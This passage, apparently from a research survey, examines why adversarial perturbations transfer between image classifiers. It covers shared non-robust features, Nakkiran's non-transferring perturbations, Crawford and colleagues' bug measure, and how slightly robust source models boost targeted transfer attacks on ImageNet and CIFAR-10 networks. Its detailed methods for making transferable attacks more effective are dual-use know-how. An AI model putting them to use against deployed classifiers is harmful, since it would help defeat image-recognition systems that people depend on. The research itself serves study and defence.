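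Coincidence is also an unlikely explanation, because two unrelated rankings of five architectures would agree completely only once in 120 times. However, one of the five is a ResNet-50, like the source, and almost any theory would predict that it learns well from the source's perturbations and is easily fooled by them. Leaving it out raises the chance of complete agreement to one in 24. The other four results are not fully independent either, since ResNet-18 belongs to the same family and DenseNet also has connections that skip layers.

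A more serious problem is that general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both accuracy and transfer rate. Similar networks may share useless quirks as well as predictive patterns. Only the predictive patterns can help a retrained model classify ordinary images, but the quirks could cause much of the transfer. Accuracy and transfer rate would then rise together even though shared features caused only part of the transfer. Quirks had this effect in the earlier example with noise coordinates, where adversarial examples transferred almost completely between two models that shared no useful features.

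Some architectures may also be better at picking up faint patterns of any kind. They would learn more from any source model's perturbations, and if they relied on such patterns after ordinary training, they might be easier for any source model to fool. With a single source model, researchers cannot distinguish this general tendency from a specific overlap with the features the ResNet-50 uses.

How well perturbations transfer depends on the source model. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, perturbations computed on a ResNet50 fooled a VGG16 about 75% of the time, but perturbations computed on the VGG16 fooled the ResNet50 only 43.18% of the time. A DenseNet121's perturbations fooled the ResNet50 77.54% of the time, so the ResNet50 was not hard to fool in general. A ranking of receiving models by how easily one source fools them may therefore not hold for another source.

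### What a stronger test would vary

A stronger version of the test would use every architecture as both a source and a receiving model, with several separately trained copies of each. Five architectures would give 25 pairs instead of five. Researchers could then test whether an architecture learns unusually well from the sources that fool it unusually often, after adjusting for how well each architecture learns overall and how easy each source's perturbations are to learn from. If VGG-16 learned little from a ResNet-50's perturbations but a great deal from another VGG-16's, its low score in the original test would reflect a difference in features. If it learned little from either, it probably has trouble learning from such images in general.

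Experiments should also vary how the source model is trained. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeats the relabelling experiment with source models at different stages of training, and with changes such as a smaller learning rate or mixup, which trains a network on blends of images. It finds that the perturbations contain less useful information when the source model has a thicker decision boundary, meaning that the model's answer changes more gradually from one class to another. It suggests that this is because such models produce perturbations that are closer to random and have little relation to the data. A new model's accuracy therefore depends on how the source model was trained, and low accuracy does not by itself show that the two models use different features.

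Differences between training methods may matter even more. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) builds relabelled datasets with models trained without labels by three methods, and tests how useful each dataset is under the same method and under others:

- Contrastive learning trains a model to recognise altered copies of the same image. Perturbations from a contrastive model gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning, but at most 18.71% under any other method.
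- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Their perturbations gave 31.08% under the same method and at most 18.07% elsewhere.
- Masked image modelling trains a model to fill in hidden parts of an image. Here the difference almost disappears, at 22.19% against 21.65% for the best other method.

The first two results suggest that which non-robust features are useful to a model depends partly on how it learns. This weakens the argument that any two models will share these features because the features belong to the data, though it is consistent with the claim that similarly trained classifiers share them. The five-architecture test could not detect this dependence because all of its models were trained as ordinary classifiers.

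An experimenter can also keep the models fixed and vary the perturbations, to test the prediction that a new model learns nothing useful from perturbations that do not transfer.

### Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations

Nakkiran tried this in response to the original paper. He started from the idea that an ordinary attack may also add real features of the attacker's target class. Photographs of planes often have a blue background, for example, so the gradient that makes a dog look like a plane to a network may also make the picture bluer. He wanted perturbations that changed one network's answer without adding such features.

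He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. For an image x with correct class y, he then searched within the budget for a perturbation that made this sum small:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the attacker's chosen class, and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term is small when f classifies the input as t. The second is small when the other ten still classify it correctly, so it penalizes steps towards t that start to cause errors in those networks.

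The resulting perturbations also failed to fool new ResNet-18s outside the group of ten, although they still fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then relabelled the perturbed CIFAR-10 images with the next class in the list, trained a new network on them, and tested it on ordinary images, scoring its answers against both the true labels and the shifted labels. His perturbation budgets were 2.5 in L2 norm and 8/255 in L-infinity norm.

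| Perturbations | Targeted transfer to a new ResNet-18 | Retrained network's accuracy, true labels | Retrained network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

As the shared-feature account predicts, the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from perturbations that did not transfer. Instead, it learned to label pictures that look like cats "deer", and it applied this rule to most of the test images.

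The permuted labels leave some doubt about why the network learned nothing. The visible content of the images predicted these labels almost perfectly, so the network may have fit them without learning fainter patterns. The second term in the attack could also have strengthened evidence for the original class, which the training labels contradicted. Crawford and colleagues reduced both problems by repeating the experiment with random labels, which the visible content does not predict. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for a network trained on ordinary perturbations.

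Even so, the test covers a limited range of features. Nakkiran chose perturbations that did not transfer to other ResNet-18s and then trained another ResNet-18 on them. If the perturbations contained predictive patterns that this architecture seldom learns, the new network might have failed to learn them too. Training a different architecture on the same images would be a stricter test of the shared-feature account.

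Nakkiran also showed that a network can be easy to fool even when, in his view, the data contain no non-robust features. He generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart under perturbations of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so in this case the weakness came from fitting the mislabelled images.

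### Why both sides claim the result

Nakkiran concludes that adversarial examples can be bugs as well as features, and that the kind an attacker finds depends on the search method. Ordinary gradient attacks find features, but bugs are also abundant. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but maintain their main claim that fixing the bugs in a model would not make it robust, because useful non-robust features would remain.

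The two sides hardly disagree about the experiment. It shows that non-robust features are not the only reason networks are vulnerable. It also favours the shared-feature account of transfer, because a new network could no longer learn from the perturbations once they stopped transferring. Engstrom and colleagues make this second point and add that the result answers Wallace's objection. The labels on Nakkiran's images match the attacked network's answers, as they do in the original relabelled set, but a network trained on his images does not learn to classify ordinary ones.

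They also say that Nakkiran's dataset "fits neatly onto the trendline" of the five-architecture graph. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The original points come from different architectures trained on the same perturbations, while Nakkiran's comes from a single architecture trained on different perturbations, so a line through all of them combines two relationships. His published transfer rates are for targeted attacks, whereas any wrong answer counts as transfer in the original graph, and his L2 budget was five times as large. The new point was also bound to lie near the bottom corner of the graph, because his construction forces the transfer rate close to zero and the misleading labels push the accuracy below chance.

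Nakkiran's figures partly undercut another argument by Engstrom and colleagues. They argue that if ordinary attacks leaked only a little non-robust evidence, a network trained on permuted labels should still rely on the robust features and predict the shifted classes. In their own experiment, the network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2%. In Nakkiran's repeat with ordinary L-infinity perturbations, it predicted the shifted class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7%. The 23.7% accuracy still shows that the perturbations contained useful evidence, but new networks do not always rely on it more than on robust features.

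### How many ordinary perturbations are bugs?

Nakkiran had to construct his perturbations specially, so his experiment doesn't show how often ordinary attacks produce similar ones. Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate this. They call an adversarial example a bug if it neither adds nor removes predictive features of the data, and identify bugs by checking how other copies of the attacked network respond.

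For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and training method but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities for the original image x and for the perturbed image x′, and calculated

JS(x, x′) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing a typical cat with a typical deer would, while a score near 0 means it hardly changed them.

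On CIFAR-10, bugs were common at small budgets and almost absent at large ones. For an ordinarily trained ResNet50, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 1/255 the network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, so the 64.3% applies only to a minority of images. It falls to 23.1% if only scores below 0.01 count as bugs. After adversarial training, the decline occurred at larger budgets, from 36.6% scoring below 0.1 at 8/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

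This measure is nearly circular as evidence about the cause of transfer, because it counts a perturbation as using data features if it affects other networks, which is nearly the same as transferring. Crawford and colleagues therefore support it with two checks that do not rely on transfer. First, when they repeated the retraining experiment with perturbations built not to transfer, a new network learned almost nothing from them. Second, they altered adversarial examples with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had applied to images during training. A network trained this way should rely on features that survive such changes. After the changes, ordinary adversarial examples were still assigned the attacker's class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those built not to transfer, 85.7% of which went back to the correct class.

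Both checks use deliberately constructed perturbations, which may differ from those that happened not to transfer at a small budget. A perturbation can also score low despite a substantial shared effect, because a confident network's probabilities change little until its margin is nearly gone. Suppose the other networks give the correct class odds of e¹⁰ to 1 over a single rival class, and a perturbation reduces those odds to e⁵ to 1. This halves their margin, measured in log-odds, but the probability of the correct class falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The score is about 0.06, so the perturbation would count as a bug at a cutoff of 0.1.

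The first-order condition also predicts this pattern with budget. A transferred perturbation has to be larger than a direct one whenever the two networks' gradients are imperfectly aligned, even if both networks use the same features with different weights. At a budget just large enough to fool the attacked network, many perturbations would fail to transfer for this reason alone. The 64.3% is therefore better read as the share of successful examples that had little visible effect on the other networks than as the share that used no predictive feature. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and that the measure may fail when separate training runs produce very different networks.

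The effect of perturbation budget helps reconcile the earlier results. Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations on the other networks and found that the smallest one that fooled a standard ResNet50 had an average L2 norm of 0.38. Ilyas and colleagues used a budget of 0.5, which would often have been enough to exploit directions that separately trained networks share. Their retraining experiment could therefore succeed even if a large share of failures at smaller budgets are model-specific.

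Crawford and colleagues also question whether a dataset alone determines which features models share. In a separate experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features a robust model used, and ordinary training on it produced a partly robust network. In the 2026 repeat, such a network classified only 2.0% of images correctly under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks at that budget scored below 0.1, so most also affected separately trained copies of the network. Ordinary training had apparently found non-robust features again in images that were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a model processes its inputs as well as on the data, which fits the differences between training methods described above.

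Finally, they connect bugs with sharp loss. In their plots, the attacked network's loss formed narrow valleys around low-scoring adversarial examples, so a small random change to the image was enough to undo the attack. Around high-scoring examples, the loss was about as smooth as around ordinary images. They then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights where the loss stays low even after small changes to those weights. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

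Sharpness-aware training did not make the features more robust. The average perturbation needed to fool the CIFAR-10 network through directions it shared with its copies stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware training seems to have removed many weaknesses specific to one network and left the shared ones in place.

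## Source models with slight adversarial training

If perturbations transfer because models share features, changing the features that a source model relies on should change how well its perturbations transfer. Adversarial training can change these features, because it discourages a network from using any feature that the training perturbations can reverse. Training with large perturbations removes most non-robust features, while training with very small ones removes only the most fragile. Networks trained with very small perturbations are slightly robust, meaning they resist only changes far smaller than those attackers normally make.

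Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slightly robust networks are much better source models than standard (ordinarily trained) networks. They concluded that a slightly robust network shares features with every standard network they tested, but that standard networks may share few features with each other. The possibility that standard networks share few features is a problem for the shared-feature account.

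### Images rebuilt from a network's features

The same researchers had begun with a test that involves no attack on the receiving model. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, they treat each unit in a network's penultimate layer as a feature. The network computes its answer from these units alone, so two images that produce the same values there get the same answer. This makes it possible to build an image that contains one network's evidence for a class and little else:

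1. Take a CIFAR-10 test image x, such as a dog, and an unrelated test image x₀, such as a truck.
2. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent until the first network's penultimate layer responds to it almost as it responds to x.
3. Label the result "dog" and show it to a second network trained separately.

Because x₀ is chosen at random, what remains of it does not predict the label on average. The second network can therefore beat chance only by responding to what gradient descent added.

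The second network in the main comparison was a standard ResNet, which got 94.1% of the original test images right. The researchers also tested a network trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Training budget of the network used for rebuilding (L2) | Standard network's accuracy | Accuracy of the network trained at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| 1/256 | 77.3% | 10.0% |
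| 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| 1/16 | 79.9% | 18.2% |
| 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| 1/2 | 69.2% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

The standard network did much better on images rebuilt from a slightly robust network than on images rebuilt from another standard one, and the pattern held with different starting weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* concludes that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones, meaning that separately trained networks are more likely to share them.

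However, 58.3% is low only by comparison with the other scores. It is well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though an image rebuilt from a standard network still looks much like x₀. The network trained at 0.5 scored 9.9% on these images, about what it would get by always predicting the class of x₀. The standard network classified what looked like a truck as a dog more than half the time, because of faint patterns from a different standard network. That is considerable overlap, at least between two networks with the same architecture.

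The right-hand column also shows that the features most widely shared in this test were ones that a properly robust network hardly responds to. The standard network did best on images rebuilt at a budget of 1/32, and on those images the network trained at 0.5 was close to guessing.

A fair comparison needs perturbations of equal size, but the researchers set no limit on how far the rebuilt image could differ from x₀. Shifting a slightly robust network's features takes a larger change to the image, so its rebuilt images probably differ more from x₀. These larger changes could affect a second network more even if the feature overlap were the same.

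*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports a test of how slight adversarial training of the source model affects transfer. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with an L2 budget of 2, using ResNet sources of varying robustness, and tested the perturbed images on standard networks with six architectures. Slight robustness in the source raised untargeted transfer a little, with a peak at a training budget of about 1/16. It greatly increased targeted transfer, which had rarely succeeded with a standard source. The sources were trained from random weights and the receiving networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so a common starting point cannot explain the improvement.

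They also repeated the rebuilding test on a lower-resolution version of Restricted ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 51.9% on images rebuilt from a standard network to 76.7% on images rebuilt from one adversarially trained with a budget of 1/32. The pattern is the same, though the absolute figures are again hard to interpret because so many of the images are of dogs.

### Entangled features and dataset artifacts

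*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes three kinds of feature to explain why slightly robust features would be more widely shared. Robust features respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Entangled features are non-robust but respond to small parts of the same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Dataset artifacts are predictive regularities unrelated to the visible object, which could arise if most photographs of one class came from the same camera.

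A perturbation of an entangled feature can look like meaningless noise because it changes a texture, such as one associated with dogs, without adding the rest of the dog. The researchers argue that non-robust features are therefore less strange than they appear in adversarial examples.

A visible pattern has many small parts, and several of them may predict the class equally well. One standard network might learn the texture of an animal's nose and another the edge of its ear, so a perturbation of the nose would fool the first network but not transfer to the second. A slightly robust network cannot depend so heavily on any one part that is easy to alter. If it combines several parts instead, an attack on it has to change several, including whichever one the receiving network uses.

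To check whether entangled features exist, the researchers trained networks on relabelled datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which non-robust features point to the assigned label. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from robust networks. If all non-robust features were artifacts unconnected with visible patterns, the rebuilt images would not contain them and the networks would do no better than chance.

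For images rebuilt at budgets from 1/32 to 1, networks trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 26.2%. These scores are well above 10%, but the leakage of robust features that Goh found with random labels could account for much of the result.

Permuting the labels provides a control because it makes robust features misleading. A network trained on permuted labels should score below 10% on the rebuilt images unless it has learned entangled features. It scored between 11.0% and 14.3%. This supports the existence of entangled features, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. The network also scored only 21.9% on ordinary test images, so it had learned little overall, and the test may have missed many entangled features.

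### Targeted attacks on ImageNet networks

Springer and colleagues then tested transfer on a larger scale. They chose 1,000 ImageNet validation images, each from a different class, and gave each a different wrong class as its target. Their source models were ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. The attack used 300 gradient steps to raise the source model's raw score for the target class, a method called logit loss. Its L-infinity budget was 16/255, so each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. To improve transfer, each step also used standard techniques. It resized, cropped and sometimes flipped the image at random, blurred the gradient slightly, and carried over part of the previous step's direction.

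An attack counted as successful if the receiving model gave the target class. A random guess among the 1,000 classes would match the target 0.1% of the time. ViT and CLIP are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP learned to match images with written descriptions instead of sorting images into the ImageNet classes.

| Receiving model | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
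|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

This attack's average success rate against the eight convolutional networks tested rose from 43.2% with a standard source model to 72.6% with a source adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, then fell to 57.4% with a budget of 1. Success against ViT and CLIP was higher with a budget of 1 than with 0.1. Success against standard networks continued to fall at larger training budgets.

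Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that standard networks rely on, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. The shared-feature account would predict this. Their attacks on adversarially trained receiving models fit the same explanation. Perturbations from standard sources did not transfer to networks trained with a budget of 3, but transfer increased substantially as the source became more robust. A perturbation seems to transfer best when the source relies on features about as fragile as those the receiving model uses.

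The low rates from standard sources partly reflect the attack method. Perturbations from the standard source made VGG16 predict the target class 40.0% of the time with logit loss but only 9.6% with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, even though the models and their features were the same in both cases. The gain from slight robustness also depended on the loss. Using a source trained at 1 raised the rate to 62.4% with logit loss and 69.3% with cross-entropy. A low targeted transfer rate may therefore mean that the attack failed to exploit features the models do share.

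### Transfer of internal representations

A receiving model might give the attacker's class because one or two very fragile features changed, or because many features changed together. To find out which, Springer and colleagues attacked the penultimate layer instead of the class. They paired each of 990 starting images with each of ten target images, making 9,900 pairs. All 1,000 images came from different classes. For each pair, they perturbed the starting image, within the same budget, so that the source model's penultimate values nearly matched those for the target image. They then gave both the perturbed image and the target image to a receiving model and measured the cosine similarity between its penultimate values for the two. A cosine of 1 would mean that the receiving model's features were in the same proportions for both images.

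| Receiving model | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 | Source trained at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The cosines and targeted success peak at roughly the same levels of source robustness. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust sources transfer many features at once, while a standard source transfers only a slight overlap of features or a few highly vulnerable ones.

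To support the second half of this conclusion, they would need to report the cosine between the starting image and the target image before any perturbation. They give an unperturbed baseline only for class success. In many convolutional networks the penultimate values cannot be negative, so even unrelated images have a positive cosine. If each value came independently from an exponential distribution, the expected cosine would be about 0.5. DenseNet121's 0.672 could therefore be mostly the similarity between any two images, or the perturbation could have raised it substantially.

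Comparisons within a row are safer because they use the same receiving model and images. Replacing a standard source model with one adversarially trained at 0.1 raised the cosine similarity by 0.195 for VGG16 but by only 0.054 for DenseNet121.

The rows also give a rough upper limit on the missing baseline, the cosine without perturbation. NASNetLarge's cosine was 0.271 with the source trained at 5, so its baseline was at most that if those perturbations did not push its features away from the target image. In that case, the standard source raised the cosine by at least 0.085, nearly a third of the rise from the source trained at 0.1. The fraction is larger if the baseline was lower. For DenseNet121, the same reasoning gives a fraction of at least 62%. Standard sources therefore seem to transfer fewer features, but not a negligible number.

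The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge, but in the same direction. VGG16's cosine similarity was 0.736 with a standard source and at most 0.749 with a slightly robust one, and CLIP's rose only from 0.768 to 0.773. ViT's rose more, from 0.269 to 0.375.

### The challenge to the shared-feature account

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *Uncovering Universal Features*, a shorter workshop version of the ImageNet study, hypothesizes that slightly robust networks have universal features, which tend to overlap with those of all other networks trained on the same dataset. If so, researchers could learn about every standard network by studying one slightly robust network. But if standard networks share few features with each other, something else must explain why perturbations transfer between them.

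The experiments do not show that standard networks share so little. A standard network recovered the intended class from another standard network's features 58.3% of the time, and adversarial examples from a standard ResNet-50 made DenseNet121 predict an arbitrary target class out of 1,000 in 77.9% of attempts. Both results would be hard to explain unless the networks relied on much of the same evidence. The claim that standard networks share little is more convincing for pairs as different as a convolutional network and a transformer, where transfer from standard sources is generally low. CLIP's 0.4% is four images in 1,000, compared with about one by guessing.

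The contrast between slightly robust and non-robust features is also less sharp than it sounds, because whether a feature is robust depends on the budget. The attack on ImageNet networks could change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-pixel image by 16/255, which gives an L2 size of up to

√150,528 × 16/255 ≈ 24

The best source model for attacking convolutional networks was trained against perturbations with an L2 size of 0.1, about 240 times smaller than the attack's size of 24. Spread evenly, a perturbation of 0.1 changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. Training against such small changes does not penalize a network for using features that an attack of size 24 can reverse.

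In the linear case described earlier, an L2 attack of size ε lowers a feature's correlation with the label by ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the data along the feature's direction. A correlation of 0.1 stays positive under the training budget of 0.1 if σ exceeds 1, but under the attack budget of 24 only if σ exceeds 240. A feature with this correlation and a σ between 1 and 240 is therefore robust to the perturbations used in training but not to an L2 attack with the larger budget. The ImageNet attacker has an L-infinity budget, so it can shift a feature by the full 24 only if the feature's direction is spread evenly over the image, but the range of σ is still wide for many directions.

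Most of the features that a slightly robust network shares with other networks are therefore still non-robust at the attack's budget. The CIFAR-10 rebuilding test supports this, because a network trained at 0.5 barely responded to the most widely shared patterns. The results suggest a narrower version of the shared-feature account, in which transfer still comes from non-robust features, but networks share moderately fragile features more than the most fragile ones.

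### Better transfer without more sharing

A slightly robust source doesn't need to share more features with the receiving model than a standard source does. We can see this in the earlier example, where each model adds up its own set of weakly predictive coordinates.

Suppose the receiving model uses 400 coordinates and the perturbation has a fixed L2 size of 4. If the source model uses n coordinates, the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over them, so each moves by 4/√n. The receiving model's margin starts with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and the average falls by 4/√n for each coordinate the two models share.

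| Source model's coordinates | Shared with the receiving model | Shift per coordinate | Receiving model's average margin | Receiving model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 84% |
| 160 | 100 | 0.32 | 8.4 | 66% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.63 | 24.2 | 89% |

The first row represents a standard source. In the second, the source has dropped 240 coordinates that the receiving model does not use. The models still share 100 coordinates, but the attacker wastes less of the perturbation on the others, so the receiving model's accuracy falls from 84% to 66%. In the third row, the source has also lost 75 of the shared coordinates. The attacker moves each remaining coordinate further, but the receiving model uses only 25 of them, so its accuracy rises to 89%. Transfer improves and then declines as the source becomes more robust, as it did in the ImageNet experiments.

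The source model's accuracy falls from 97.7% with 400 coordinates to 89.7% with 160 and 73.6% with 40. Real networks that are slightly robust lose much less accuracy, because real features differ in how well they predict the label and a network can keep the most predictive ones.

The example assumes that slight adversarial training removes unshared features first. If it removed 240 coordinates at random, the source would keep 160, of which about 40 would be shared, and the receiving model's accuracy would rise to 91% instead of falling to 66%. Nothing in the example justifies the assumption, since all the coordinates are equally predictive and equally fragile. In real data, the most fragile features might be less widely shared because they are more likely to arise by chance in one training run, or because many are interchangeable and each network learns only a few. Springer and colleagues'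 experiments are consistent with this but do not measure which features adversarial training removes.

Slight adversarial training might also help by making the source model's gradient change more slowly between nearby images. That would improve transfer even if the features stayed the same. Neither the rebuilding test nor the transfer tests can rule out this explanation, because both rely on gradient descent through the source model.

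### Later tests with slightly robust sources

By 2025, slightly robust source models were an accepted technique among researchers developing targeted attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used ResNet sources adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.01 and attacked 1,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. With logit loss, replacing a standard ResNet-50 source with the slightly robust one raised targeted success from 13.4% to 23.2% against Swin, a transformer, from 9.1% to 26.1% against Inception-v3, and from 70.0% to 78.6% against DenseNet121. Success against VGG16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%.

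The fall for VGG16 is an exception to the claim that slightly robust sources transfer better to every standard network. VGG16 also became harder to fool when Zeng and colleagues used cross-entropy instead of logit loss, and when they used the strongest attack they tested. Springer and colleagues had found a large improvement for VGG16 at a training budget of 0.1, so 0.01 may be too little for some receiving models. The two teams also used different images and different copies of the networks. With the strongest attack, a slightly robust source raised the average success rate over the four receiving models only from 60.9% to 64.9%, so a good attack method seems to provide part of the same benefit.

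Zeng and colleagues also tested another explanation for failed transfer: different networks use different parts of an image to recognize the same class. An ordinary targeted attack may place its evidence for "marmoset" in one region while the receiving model relies on another. Their method attacks many small blocks of the image as well as the whole, so that each block carries evidence for the target class. With a standard ResNet-50 source and logit loss, this raised success against Swin from 13.4% to 28.8%, more than the slightly robust source achieved with the ordinary attack. Combining the block method with the slightly robust source raised it to 41.6%.

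This result is further evidence against the idea that standard networks share very little. The block method more than doubled the rate at which Swin predicted the target class without changing the standard source's features, so the ordinary attack must have left much of what the two networks share unused.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) appear to contradict the earlier studies. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under direct attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten as source models for nine attacks on the other defended models. Each attack was untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The correlation between a source's robustness and the success of its perturbations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They concluded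 that robustness was not a significant factor.

Their test covers a different range of robustness. The models come from RobustBench, a public collection of defences against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, which have an L2 size of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The best slightly robust sources on that dataset were trained with L2 budgets of about 1/32 to 1/16, roughly 30 to 60 times smaller, so the test starts well past the peak that Springer and colleagues found. The receiving models were also all defended, and they rely on different features from the standard networks against which slight robustness mainly helped.

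With only ten source models, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so Fenaux and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship. And a correlation is a poor way to detect an effect that rises and then falls.

Their comparison with undefended receiving models does extend the earlier curve. Averaged over the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, undefended sources produced an error rate of 77.4% in undefended receiving models, compared with 20.7% to 28.2% for three defended sources. The undefended receiving models misclassified 6.0% of unperturbed images. Against defended receiving models, the order reversed. Undefended sources produced an error rate of 14.8% and defended sources produced 19.4% to 21.3%, compared with 12.3% without an attack. Strongly robust sources are poor at fooling standard networks but somewhat better than undefended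 sources at fooling robust ones, as the shared-feature account would predict.

One attack, LGV, broke this pattern. It continues to train the source model at a high learning rate before attacking it. With the most robust of the three defended sources, LGV produced a 95.5% error rate in undefended models, close to the 98.4% it achieved with undefended sources. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training overrides the source's adversarial training and makes the source less robust, but they did not measure its robustness afterward. If they are right, the source might also recover features that it had stopped using.

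*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a result that at first seems to conflict with both earlier studies. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, a plain untargeted attack computed on a strongly robust Swin-B fooled four standard ImageNet models 78.5% of the time on average. The same attack computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard models only 6.2% of the time. But the two source models have different architectures, and one of the four models fooled by the robust Swin-B's perturbations was a standard Swin-B. With an attack designed for transfer, perturbations computed on the standard ResNet-50 also fooled the same three models 71.9% of the time. A large untargeted perturbation can also cause errors by damaging the image, which is the reason given in the study for preferring a budget of 4/255.

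At the smaller budget, transfer between standard and robust models was low in both directions. The plain attack on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard one 5.6% of the time, and the reverse attack succeeded 0.4% of the time. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the rates differ because robust models respond to compact regions around the object, which standard models also use, while standard models respond to many scattered pixels that robust models ignore.

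Transfer between classifiers with the same type of defence was higher but still modest. Among four adversarially trained models with different architectures, the plain attack transferred between 1.4% and 13.6% of the time. These rates are low partly because the receiving models are hard to fool. For example, a robust ViT-B misclassified 42.0% of images attacked directly and 13.6% of those attacked using a robust Swin-B, so the transferred attack was about a third as effective as the direct one.

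Defences that clean an image before classifying it gave a much higher average of 80.4%, but they all used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so this figure partly reflects a weakness they already shared. The study argues that the shared classifier cannot fully explain the result, because perturbations computed through a simple averaging filter fooled four of the five systems with diffusion-based cleaning less than 14% of the time. The classifier results are better evidence about shared features because those models had no component in common, but those models were trained against perturbations dozens of times larger than the ones that make a network slightly robust.

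## Source models with smoother or flatter loss

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that slight adversarial training helps adversarial examples transfer by making the source model's gradient change more slowly between nearby images. They explain transfer by the smoothness of the source model and the similarity between its gradients and those of the receiving model, both of which they can measure without identifying any feature.

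### How to measure smoothness and similarity

Gradient similarity is the cosine from the first-order condition, averaged over images. Smoothness determines how far an attacker can trust the gradient at the original image as the image changes. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue over images:

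σ = E[λₘₐₓ(∇ₓ² ℓ(x, y))]

A perturbation of size ε can change a model's gradient by roughly σε, where σ is smaller for smoother models. A gradient much longer than σε therefore keeps its direction, while a shorter one can end up pointing in any direction.

Roughness in the source model's loss can weaken an attack even when two models use the same feature. As an invented example, suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit that the image moves in a direction both models use. Now add ripples in a second direction, with an amplitude of 0.01 and a distance of 0.02 between crests. The ripples hardly affect the loss, but their steepest slope is 3.1, about three times the slope in the shared direction. Where they are steepest, the gradient has a cosine of only 0.30 with the shared direction, so a single step of 0.5 along the gradient moves the image 0.15 in the shared direction, compared with 0.5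 without the ripples.

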